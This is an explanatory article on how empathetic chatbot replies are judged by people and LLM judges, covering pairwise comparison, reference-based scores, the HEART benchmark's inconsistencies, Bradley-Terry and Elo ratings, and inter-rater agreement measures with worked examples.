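# Pairwise judging of empathetic chatbot replies by people and language models

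## Supportive replies and the ways of judging them

Pairwise judging is a way of comparing chatbots that offer emotional support. Researchers show a person or a language model two possible replies to a conversation in which someone describes a problem, and ask which reply is more empathetic. They repeat this over many conversations and count how often each chatbot's reply wins. These judgments are opinions, with no correct answers to check them against, so the results depend on who judges and how the researchers phrase the question.

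Suppose a woman, the seeker, writes that her father has moved into a care home and that her brother has not visited. The supporter, who may be a person or a chatbot, asks how the visits are going. She answers that she drives over every evening, that last night her father did not know who she was, and that she sat in the car park for an hour afterwards. The dialogue history is the conversation up to this point, where a supportive reply is due. One candidate reply is "I'm so sorry you're going through this. That sounds incredibly hard, and everything you're feeling is valid." The other is "You went on your own again, and this time he didn't know you. No wonder you couldn't drive home. Does your brother know how bad last night was?"

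The first reply is warm but would fit almost any bad news, while the second fits only this woman. In a pairwise judgment, a rater (a human who judges replies) reads the history and both replies without knowing who wrote them, and picks one. In a pointwise rating, the rater sees a single reply and gives it a score, often from 1 to 5. Researchers may give raters a rubric, a set of written criteria, or leave them to use their own judgment. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to do the rater's job. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, used human raters, who chose without a rubric, and LLM judges, which were given one with five criteria.

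A small human study in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) is typical of current practice. Three annotators each read 100 pairs of anonymous replies and answered "A", "B" or "tie" to separate questions about empathy, relevance and overall quality.

### Why a reference reply does not settle the matter

Several different replies could help the woman in the example. A supporter might suggest that she skip tonight's visit, or ask what her father was like before he fell ill. Older evaluation methods don't account for this. They measure how many words the chatbot's reply shares with the reference, which is the reply a human supporter wrote.

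The best known of these scores is BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. Let P₁ be the share of single words in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the reference, and P₂ the same share for pairs of adjacent words. BLEU-2 is √(P₁ × P₂), with a deduction for replies shorter than the reference. Suppose the human supporter wrote "I am so sorry that he did not know you". The chatbot reply "I am so sorry that you did not win it" makes no sense, but eight of its ten words and five of its nine word pairs match, so it scores √(0.80 × 0.56), or about 0.67. If the chatbot instead answers "Sitting alone in the car park sounds awful", it scores zero because it shares no word with the reference.

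Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested how closely such scores match human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the best of nine automatic measures, BLEU-2, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings. On technical help conversations, none of the nine had a statistically reliable correlation. The human judges, split at random into two groups, agreed with each other at about 0.95, so inconsistent judging doesn't explain the weak correlations. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) compared whole systems and found a correlation of −0.88 between human scores and BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words. People tended to give lower scores to systems that stuck more closely to the reference wording.

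Scores that compare meanings instead of words do better. In *ER-EDF* (2026), two such scores picked the same reply as human annotators in about 75% of judgments, where chance would give 50%. The size of the score gap was a much weaker guide to how consistently people preferred a reply, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for one of the scores. *EmoStance* (2026) treats similarity scores only as diagnostics. That caution is justified, because its own system scored well on several of them while sometimes falling back on safe, short or formulaic phrases. A 2025 shared task on emotional support, described in *Emotional Support with LLM-based Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2025), still scored entries on word overlap, using BLEU and two related measures.

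### Three things called empathy

If replies have to be judged by opinion, it matters which kind of empathy is being judged. A reply can express empathy, for instance by naming a feeling or asking about it. An onlooker can perceive empathy in the text, and the seeker may or may not experience it when reading the reply.

Counselling research has long made a similar distinction. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* summarises a cycle described by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard. The helper senses what the other person feels (empathic resonance) and communicates that understanding (expressed empathy), and the other person feels understood or does not (received empathy). Nobody can observe resonance in a transcript, and pairwise judging leaves open whether a chatbot has any. The rater is neither the helper nor the person in need of help, and so has no place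 in the cycle.

In two studies, people's ratings of their own empathy were not closely related to how LLM judges or patients rated it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people comfort a simulated person in trouble. How empathetic participants said they were by nature explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how much empathy LLM judges found in their messages. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* examined 41 consultations about advanced breast cancer. Patients rated the clinician's empathy at 85 out of 100 on average, while clinicians rated their own at 62, with no significant relation between the two ratings. With so few consultations, the study could have missed a modest relation but is unlikely to have missed a close one.

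Onlookers can also miss what a text contains. Lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found three styles of reply about equally helpful, although the styles differed substantially in how often they endorsed or reframed the seeker's view. Kumar and colleagues note that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from an AI than when they believe a comparable reply came from a human. Blinded raters don't know the source, so their ratings can't capture this effect. *HEART* explicitly measures how empathetic replies sound to evaluators and does not establish how supported a seeker would feel.

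### What the wording of the question picks out

Raters given only the word "empathetic" can't tell which of these to report. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews with chatbot users, whose definitions of empathy covered both inner processes (understanding, resonating, caring) and outward acts (expressing and helping). One participant saw empathy in practical guidance, though a rater might find the same guidance useful but cold.

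More specific wordings narrow the choice. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) list the questions from four frameworks, three already published and one of their own. Among the published ones, EPITOME's questions concern features of the text, while those in Perceived Empathy have the rater predict the seeker's reaction. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants instead said how much each reply made them feel heard.

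| Question, in substance | Source | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply express warmth, compassion or concern? | EPITOME, in Kumar and colleagues (2025) | The text |
| Would the reply make the seeker feel understood? | Perceived Empathy, in Kumar and colleagues (2025) | An onlooker's forecast of the seeker's experience |
| Do I feel heard? | *Empathy on Demand* | The reader's own experience |
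| Which message best continues the conversation, naturally and empathically? | *HEART* | An onlooker's impression of empathy and conversational fit together |

In the care home example, a rater looking for expressions of warmth could reasonably pick the first reply. The same rater might pick the second if asked which reply would make the seeker feel more heard, since it repeats what she said. The second reply also better fits the criterion "best continues the conversation", but partly because it ends with a question, which is a different merit. *HEART* describes its task in several ways, including which reply is "more supportive" and which has the better "overall empathic quality". A reply that gives sound advice can be the more supportive of the two but the less empathetic.

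Wording may also affect how far raters agree. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tried 13 phrasings of questions about general chat. When they asked which of two speakers was interesting and which boring, 86.7% of answers agreed, compared with 69.6% when they asked only which was "more boring to talk to". But they used one hand-picked pair of conversations per task and about 20 answers per question, so the gap is three or four answers and could be chance. They also caution that raters can agree with each other and still read the question differently from its author. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reused their best phrasings and stressed that asking which speaker is more engaging measures something different from asking which sounds more human.

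### EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv

Most dialogue histories in this research come from two public collections. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, EmpatheticDialogues, which contains 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.3 messages each, between 810 US workers hired on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each worker was offered a few emotion words from a list of 32, chose one, and described in one to three sentences a time they had felt that way. They then talked about it with a second worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. The listeners received no training. Many of the emotions are pleasant, such as pride at a promotion, so a good reply is often to congratulate the speaker. By 2022, 26 studies had used the collection for evaluation, according to the review *Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2022).

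ESConv is closer to what people usually mean by "support". To build it, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, taught crowdworkers a three-stage method (explore the problem, comfort, suggest action) and admitted only the 425 of 5,449 applicants who passed a test. Before each chat, support seekers described a problem and rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5. Supporters labelled each message with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or reflecting feelings, and seekers rated the support during the chat. The conversations average about 30 messages.

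In ESConv, seekers' emotional intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on average. This is weaker evidence about peer support than it looks, because conversations were normally kept only if intensity fell by at least one point. After this and other filters, 1,053 of 2,472 conversations remained; later versions have about 1,300. ESConv therefore consists mostly of chats that went well. It also contains peer support, not crisis counselling, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that the peers talk about themselves more freely than professional norms allow.

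The original ESConv paper and later work on the dataset give further reason to distrust reference replies. Liu and Zheng's team trained one model to choose a strategy before writing and another to write directly. The strategy model scored slightly lower on BLEU-2 (5.35 against 5.45 out of 100), yet people who had chatted with both preferred its support by 51 to 34, with the rest tied. That lead falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold, but the BLEU scores favored the other model. *HEART*, which took its dialogue histories from ESConv, included the original supporters' replies, which serve as the references, in its ranking. They came last of 18 entries, below every model.

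### From rating scales to LLM judges

Rashkin and colleagues used pointwise ratings, collecting at least 100 per model, from 1 to 5, on empathy, relevance and fluency. This worked while the differences were large. Their basic text-generating model averaged 2.31 for empathy, the same model trained on EmpatheticDialogues averaged 3.25, and the human replies 4.19.

Li, Weston and Roller argued that such scales are flawed because some raters are stricter than others, and because the first system a rater sees affects the scores for the next. They proposed showing raters two whole conversations side by side and asking them to choose between them. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) gives some support to the idea. Its annotators differed in the scores they gave, but generally placed the reply written to be empathetic above the neutral and unempathetic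 ones. Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu (2022), in *iEval*, combined rating with comparison by having each person chat with four bots and then sort them into bad, okay and good. They had the chatters do the judging on the grounds that a third party may underestimate another person's distress.

*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024 and describes a shift from specialised chatbot models to general-purpose LLMs. Scores for LLM replies now cluster near the top. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave replies from three LLMs average empathy scores of 4.18, 4.14 and 4.20, too close to tell apart, and gave replies from people with a background in psychology 3.71. Asking judges to choose between two replies may reveal any differences that such averages hide.

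However, pairwise comparison takes more work as the number of models grows. Four models make six pairs and sixteen make 120, and each pair needs many judgments. This is a large part of why LLM judges are appealing. *Leveraging Chain of Thought towards Empathetic Spoken Dialogue without Corresponding Question-Answering Data* (2025) used GPT-4o to score single replies from 1 to 5 and GPT-4 to choose between two models. *HEART* combined human raters and LLM judges in a project of 42,000 pairwise comparisons.

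Researchers use the results mainly to rank models, as *HEART* does with a rating like those of chess players. Developers can also use them as training data to make a model produce more replies like the winners. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is an open collection of human choices for general tasks, in which annotators also record whether the preferred reply is "better" or "much better". *HEART* warns that, in emotional support, training purely on such preferences could make replies ever more polished and uniformly warm without making them the most helpful.

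## Choosing between two replies

Before collecting pairwise judgments, researchers decide what to hide from the rater, which reply to show first and whether to accept "no difference" as an answer. These decisions can change a chatbot's share of wins by several percentage points.

### What raters see and what they may answer

Blinding raters requires more than removing the writers' names. If one reply is four tidy paragraphs and the other is a single line with a typo, most raters will guess which one a person wrote. Researchers can reduce such clues by asking people and models for replies of the same length and format.

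Order matters because raters may lean towards one position. Suppose they would choose chatbot X's reply over chatbot Y's 60% of the time if position had no effect, and that appearing first adds eight percentage points while appearing second subtracts eight. X then wins 68% of comparisons if its reply always comes first, 52% if it always comes second, and about 60% if a coin toss decides the order for each pair. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human choices on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages for *PRIMEAPE*. Excluding ties, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. They may have leaned towards the first answer, or the better answers may have come first more often. Random order rules out the second explanation.

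Some researchers require raters to choose one reply, while others allow ties. A tie can mean that both replies are good, that both are bad, or that the rater can't weigh one merit against another. The frequency of ties depends heavily on the question and the raters. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose a tie in 13.8% of judgments of overall quality but 38.4% of judgments of naturalness. For naturalness, ties ranged from 2.5% of judgments in Hindi to 95.1% in French, which probably reflects annotators' habits more than the answers.

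*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, but they were about 35% more common on questions that were very easy or had an objective answer. A draw therefore often reflects the question more than the models' relative quality. Few questions in emotional support have an objective answer, so draws there may have other causes.

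With a forced choice, a rater who sees no difference has to guess. If the guesses split evenly between the two systems, the result is the same as allowing ties and giving each system half of them. Undecided raters may instead pick whichever reply they read first, in which case the comparison is fair only if the order is random.

Researchers can also ask judges how much better the winner is. *HEART* uses a five-step scale from "+" to "+++++" and gives stronger preferences more weight in its ranking. This records the strength of each preference, which a simple choice does not, but the weighting can reverse a result. Suppose X wins three of five comparisons by "+" and loses the other two by "++++". X wins 60% of the comparisons but gets only 3 of the 11 weighted points, or 27%. If both "++++" verdicts came from a rater who marks everything that way, the result would depend on that rater's habit.

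### The case for comparing

The main argument for comparison, made by Li and colleagues, is that some raters are stricter than others. Of the two replies to the woman whose father is in a care home, a strict rater might give the generic one 2 out of 5 and the specific one 3, while a generous rater gives them 4 and 5. Both prefer the specific reply. But if the strict rater had scored only the specific reply and the generous rater only the generic one, the generic reply would have scored higher, 4 to 3. In a pairwise judgment the same person sees both replies, so it doesn't matter how strict she is.

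Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this with art experts. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, both rated and compared the same 150 works on five qualities. The researchers measured how closely the experts' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the gap tended to be wider for the more subjective qualities. Comparisons had an advantage because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once per quality. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the gap remained when they equalised the number of judgments.

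Two other studies also support comparing over rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people judged captions faster and agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), LLM judges predicted people's emotional reactions to news items. A ranking built from five judges' pairwise choices matched the human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. None of this evidence comes from supportive replies, but people also reasonably differ about paintings and emotional reactions.

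### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't show whether either reply is any good. If two chatbots answer the woman in the example with "Cheer up!", a rater can call a tie or pick one at random, and the result looks the same as it would for two excellent replies. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, used blind comparisons to judge how natural speech sounded, but scored written text in the videos because a tie between two illegible captions would have hidden the failure. Zhao and colleagues combined the methods by ordering the paintings with comparisons and fixing the scale with the ratings on which experts agreed closely.

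Comparing single replies also misses faults that appear only over a longer conversation, such as repetition, so Li and colleagues compared whole conversations. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) also compared whole conversations, using the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Madani and Srihari's *ESC-Judge* automates the comparison for emotional support. It generates realistic help-seekers and compares models using a counselling theory in which the helper explores the problem, offers insight and then moves to action.

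Raters' combined choices may also fail to form a ranking, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one reply is warm, another specific and a third practical. Rater 1 ranks them warm, specific, practical; rater 2 ranks them specific, practical, warm; and rater 3 ranks them practical, warm, specific. By two votes to one, warm beats specific, specific beats practical, and practical beats warm, so the group has no favourite. Conflicts between criteria are common enough to make this possible. In 10.2% of Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another.

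Which reply wins can depend on the user the judge is choosing for. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges compare answers to programming problems on behalf of different users. In one match-up, the same model won 3% of comparisons for a beginner and 91% for an advanced programmer. Although these were simulated users and programming tasks, people seeking emotional support also differ in what they want, and a single win rate averages over those differences.

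Finally, comparing replies in pairs can take too many judgments, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of entries. *HEART* ranks 18 entries, which form 153 pairs. Comparing every pair on all 300 dialogue histories, with five human judgments per comparison, would take 229,500 judgments, or 15,300 for each of 15 raters. Rating every reply five times would take 27,000. For this reason, *DISRQAD* (2026), a collection of digitally sharpened images, used comparisons in a pilot and ratings for the full dataset. Zhao and colleagues had experts judge only half of the possible pairs, and estimated that the resulting ranking would be almost the same as one based on all pairs (rank correlation 0.986).

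### How HEART set up its comparisons

*HEART* has 300 dialogue histories based on ESConv. To choose the 280 regular ones, the researchers looked for moments when the seeker reveals distress or asks for help, and when several kinds of reply would be reasonable. They removed cases that involve explicit plans for self-harm or call for clinical expertise. For the other 20, which they call adversarial, a language model rewrote the seeker's messages to make the seeker angry or resistant. The hostility is present from the start in some and builds up or breaks out midway in others.

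Twelve people, some of them clinicians, wrote the new human replies, three for each history. Each model wrote one. Both had a limit of one to three sentences, so length doesn't reveal the author. But the researchers told the models to acknowledge the seeker's feelings, and told the human writers to sound natural and respect boundaries. Acknowledging feelings is one of the rubric's criteria, so the models may have had an advantage.

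The researchers hid the source of each reply and randomised the order. Judges had to pick the reply with better overall empathic quality, then rate how strongly they preferred it. They could also mark one reply as clearly better on any of the five rubric criteria. Fifteen human raters took part, and each pair received five human judgments. LLM judges from the GPT and Claude families also compared replies, but did not judge those from their own family.

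*Do Language Models Offer Support the Way Humans Do?* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *HEART* paper, lists two of its six authors at Hippocratic AI. The company makes Polaris 4.0, which ranked second, just behind GPT-5. The *HEART* paper also highlights Polaris as the only model that both scores above the human baseline and replies fast enough for voice calls. This connection is a reason to want the methods described clearly, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong. The description is unclear in several places.

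### Contradictions in the HEART paper

The most important contradiction is that the methods section rules out ties, but the results include them. When a model's reply was compared with a human's, the model's won 46.8% of comparisons, the human's won 35.8%, and 17.4% were ties. The ties may come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers say allowed draws. They may also come from how votes were counted. Five raters who must each choose a reply can't split evenly, but the remaining four could if the researchers excluded one for carelessness.

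The two usual ways to turn these figures into one number are to drop the ties or to split them equally. Dropping them gives the models 46.8 / (46.8 + 35.8), or 56.7%, and splitting them gives 46.8 + 8.7, or 55.5%. The second figure is closer to what a forced choice would produce if undecided raters guessed evenly. The models' share would be 46.8% if every tie went to the human replies and 64.2% if every tie went to the models. The models keep a majority if they win at least about a fifth of the ties.

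Other details conflict too:

- The methods section gives 15 human raters, while the caption to the diagram of the procedure gives eight. Eight could be the number left after exclusions, but that would mean losing almost half.
- By one account the human raters chose without a rubric, and by another everyone used it. If the raters and the LLM judges read the same criteria and sample replies, some of their agreement may come from the shared instructions.
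- The number of models is 16 in one place and 18 in another. The ranking has 18 rows, and two of them are for human replies, so 16 is probably right.
- The row called "Average Human" contains, according to the methods section, the top-scoring of the three human replies to each history. In that case the models faced something better than an average person.
- On the adversarial histories, ratings were supposedly similar to those on the regular ones for all systems, yet the leading models supposedly lost their lead over the human replies. Twenty histories are too few to settle which is true.

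No later version appears to resolve these points. Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, a web page about the company's next model, still cites the January 2026 paper.

### Turning choices into ratings

To rank many systems, researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. The model gives each system a positive strength s. The chance that system 1 beats system 2 is

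P(1 beats 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

A system with strength 3 beats one with strength 2 in 60% of comparisons. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the observed choices. Not every pair of systems has to be compared directly, because two systems can be linked through common opponents. A system that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher value would always fit its record better.

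*HEART* converts the strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use. Let θ be the natural logarithm of a system's strength and θ̄ the average over all systems. The rating is

R = 1500 + 400 × (θ − θ̄) / ln 10.

Substituting this into the first formula gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Two systems with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 70 points gives a system a 60% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives it odds of ten to one. Only the differences between ratings matter. The average of 1500 is a convention, so a rating of 1600 doesn't mean that a chatbot's support is good.

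The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across systems. If system 1 beats system 2 with odds of two to one, and system 2 beats system 3 with odds of three to one, then system 1 must beat system 3 with odds of six to one. The formula therefore can't represent a cycle like the one among the warm, specific and practical replies. If each of those replies beat the next equally often, the formula would give all three the same strength, and the results wouldn't show the cycle.

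Ties need separate treatment because the standard Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for them. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes extensions that add ties as a third outcome. In the best-known extension, by Davidson, ties are most likely between evenly matched systems. Tang and colleagues looked for this pattern in Chatbot Arena and found little sign of it. They predicted votes slightly better when they left the ratings unchanged after a tie.

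In *HEART*, models lead people by 47 points when ties are dropped and by 38 when ties are split. That difference of about eight points is as large as the gap between GPT-5 (1611.8) and Polaris 4.0 (1604.0).

The paper's margins of error are also too narrow. For a system with n comparisons, the researchers use a standard error of √(1/n) for θ, but the usual formula for unweighted choices gives at least twice that, √(4/n). If the 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly over 18 entries, each entry would have about 4,700. The 95% margin would be about 5 rating points with the paper's formula and at least 10 with the usual one, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

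### Why HEART's ratings and win rates don't match

*HEART* lists a win rate beside each rating, but the listed win rates are far from those the ratings imply. GPT-5's rating is 111.8 points above the average of 1500. The Elo formula gives it a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−111.8/400)), or about 66%, of beating an average opponent. Its listed win rate is 85.9%, which would require a lead of about 314 points.

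| Entry in *HEART* | Rating | Chance against an average opponent, from the rating | Listed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1611.8 | 66% | 85.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1561.8 | 59% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 1504.0 | 51% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1477.7 | 47% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471.0 | 46% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 | 34% | 13.8% |
| Original ESConv replies | 1343.1 | 29% | 11.2% |

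GPT-5's win rate is too high to be explained by easy opponents, since its rating implies a win rate of only 82% even against the original ESConv replies, the weakest entry. Other entries show the same mismatch, with win rates at both ends of the table more spread out than the ratings imply. The order differs too, as Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher rating than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but a lower win rate.

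The most likely explanation is that the columns measure different things. The ratings come from choices weighted by strength. One part of the paper describes the win rate as the share of comparisons that a system won on the main question. Another describes it as an additional measure that combines the LLM judges' preferences on the five criteria. If the second description is right, the win rate excludes the human raters and is based on a different question.

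The weighting alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If better systems also tend to win by more, weighting should spread the ratings out, but these are bunched together. Ties would explain part of the gap if the researchers counted each one as half a win for both systems in the ratings but left ties out of the win rates. But with ties at 17.4%, that would lower GPT-5's win rate only from 85.9% to about 80%. Some software also pulls estimated strengths towards the average to make them more stable, which would bunch the ratings like this, but the paper doesn't mention it. Until the researchers release the individual judgments, as they plan to, the win rate of 85.9% is not evidence that human raters preferred GPT-5 that often.

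Hippocratic AI's page on Polaris 5.0 has since added a third kind of figure, *HEART* win rates with a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge for most tasks. Changing the judge can change a win rate even if the replies stay the same, so these figures shouldn't be compared with either column of the original ranking. The *HEART* paper recommends against using its scores in marketing without clear documentation of the test conditions and a human baseline.

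## Measuring agreement between raters

A chatbot's win rate is hard to trust if a second group of raters would have picked different winners. Researchers therefore report how much their raters agree, either as a plain percentage or as a coefficient that adjusts for agreement by chance. Depending on the assumptions behind this adjustment, the same votes can produce a good score or a very poor one.

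In an invented example, five raters compare a reply from chatbot X with a reply from chatbot Y on each of ten dialogue histories. A coin toss decides which reply appears as A and which as B, and every rater must pick one. Across the ten pairs, reply A receives 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 votes.

### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of judgments on which two raters give the same answer. There are ten ways to choose two raters out of five. If all five vote the same way, all ten combinations agree. If the vote is 4 to 1, the four in the majority form six agreeing combinations, so agreement on that pair is 0.6. If it is 3 to 2, the majority forms three and the minority one, so agreement is 0.4. In the invented test, four pairs are unanimous, four split 4 to 1 and two split 3 to 2. Raw agreement is therefore

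(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.72.

Researchers could instead report the share of votes that match the majority on each pair. Here that is 42 of 50, or 84%, which sounds much better than 72% even though the votes are the same. An agreement percentage could refer to either measure unless the report defines it.

Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would occur by chance. The University of York teaching page *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the example of 94 schoolchildren who were asked in a questionnaire, and again in an interview, whether they had ever smoked. Their answers matched in 91.5% of cases. But about 70% said yes each time, so unrelated answers would have matched in about 57% of cases.

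### Cohen's kappa for two raters

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters actually achieve:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. It is negative if they agree less often than that.

*A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (Cohen, 1960) introduced kappa for two raters who judge the same items and give unordered answers, such as A or B. Chance agreement, Pₑ, depends on how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two of the five raters agree on eight of the ten pairs, and one votes for A 50% of the time and the other 70%. If their votes were unrelated, both would choose A in 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of cases and both would choose B in 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or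 0.60.

### Fleiss' kappa for several raters

Studies of chatbot replies usually have more than two raters, and not all of them judge every pair. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended kappa to this situation. Every item must have the same number of judgments, but different people can judge different items. *HEART*, with 15 raters and five judgments per pair, fits this design.

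Since the raters can change from item to item, Fleiss' formula uses the overall share of each answer instead of each person's habits. With two answers,

Pₑ = p_A² + p_B²,

where p_A and p_B are the shares of all votes that went to A and B. In the invented test, A received 25 of the 50 votes, so Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and

κ = (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

*HEART* describes Fleiss' kappa as the many-rater version of Cohen's kappa, as many papers do. Strictly, it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which also pools the raters' answers. Banerjee and colleagues explain in *Beyond kappa* (1999) that a version of kappa that assumes both raters have the same underlying rate of each answer is equivalent to Scott's pi. Scott's pi is usually close to Cohen's kappa. For the two raters above, pi is 0.58 and kappa is 0.60.

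### Krippendorff's alpha for missing or ordered answers

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement that would result if chance had produced the answers. With two answers and no missing votes, Dₒ is 1 minus the raw agreement, or 0.28 in the invented test. Dₑ is the chance that two votes drawn from the whole set of 50 differ. After drawing one vote for A, 25 of the remaining 49 votes are for B, so

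Dₑ = 2 × (25 × 25) / (50 × 49) = 0.51,

and alpha is 1 − 0.28 / 0.51, or 0.45. This is slightly above Fleiss' kappa because alpha includes a correction for small samples. With thousands of votes the two would be practically identical.

Alpha's main advantage is that it allows missing votes. Suppose one of the raters who chose A on the fifth pair had skipped it, leaving two votes for each reply. That pair now has four votes, so Fleiss' original formula no longer applies. To calculate alpha, researchers compare the remaining votes and weight each pair by its number of votes. The result is still 0.45. A pair with only one vote drops out because that vote has nothing to be compared with. If raters skip the pairs they find hardest, however, alpha will make agreement look better than it is.

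Alpha also works with ordered answers. If raters score a reply from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5, so researchers can give larger disagreements more weight. A common weight is the squared difference, which counts a gap of four points sixteen times as heavily as a gap of one. Krippendorff gives a formula for ranks, in which the weight depends on how many ratings fall between the two answers. In his example with four observers and five possible answers, alpha is 0.743 if the answers are treated as unordered and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. For two raters, *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives partial credit when their answers are close.

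In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored 43 answers from a university chatbot for correctness, from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa was 0.519. Alpha for ordered scores, which gives less weight to small disagreements, was higher at 0.687 because the raters often split between 1 and 2.

When raters in pairwise judging also record how strongly they prefer a reply, as in *HEART*, their ratings form an ordered scale. A rater who prefers A by "+" and one who prefers B by "+" are close on that scale, even though they chose different winners. A study that reports which reply won should measure agreement on the winner.

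| Measure | Raters | Missing judgments | Ordered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two or more | Possible | Order ignored |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Both must judge an item for it to count | Only in the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number for every item, not always the same people | Not in the original formula | Order ignored |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, in any number per item | Possible | Possible |

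In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose alpha as the standard measure, partly because researchers are unsure which of the many coefficients to use. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) also favour weighted coefficients like alpha for many tasks, but warn that the weights make the result even harder to interpret.

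### The same votes coded by chatbot

The answers so far, "A" and "B", are only positions on the screen. Researchers can also record which chatbot wrote the reply that each rater chose. Suppose chatbot X's reply was A in the first five pairs and B in the last five. X then received 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 votes. It won a majority on every pair and 42 of the 50 votes overall.

Raw agreement is still 0.72, since two raters who chose the same reply also chose the same chatbot. But X received 84% of the votes, so chance agreement rises to

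Pₑ = 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73,

and kappa becomes (0.72 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about −0.04 before rounding the inputs. Alpha falls to −0.02. The raters have apparently gone from moderate agreement to none, although nobody changed a vote.

The kappa coded by position shows that raters choose the same one of two replies more often than they would by tossing coins. The kappa coded by chatbot takes out X's overall lead, and it shows that raters don't agree on which dialogue histories suit X better or worse. The votes would have looked much the same if every rater had voted for X with a probability of 84% on every pair.

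For most pairwise studies, the position coding is the right one, because the raters' task is to pick the better of two replies. It is only safe if the replies are shown in random order. If X had always appeared as A, the two codings would be the same and kappa would be −0.04. A slight preference for one position changes chance agreement very little. Ignoring ties, even the preference for answer A in *PRIMEAPE* would raise it only from 0.50 to between 0.51 and 0.54.

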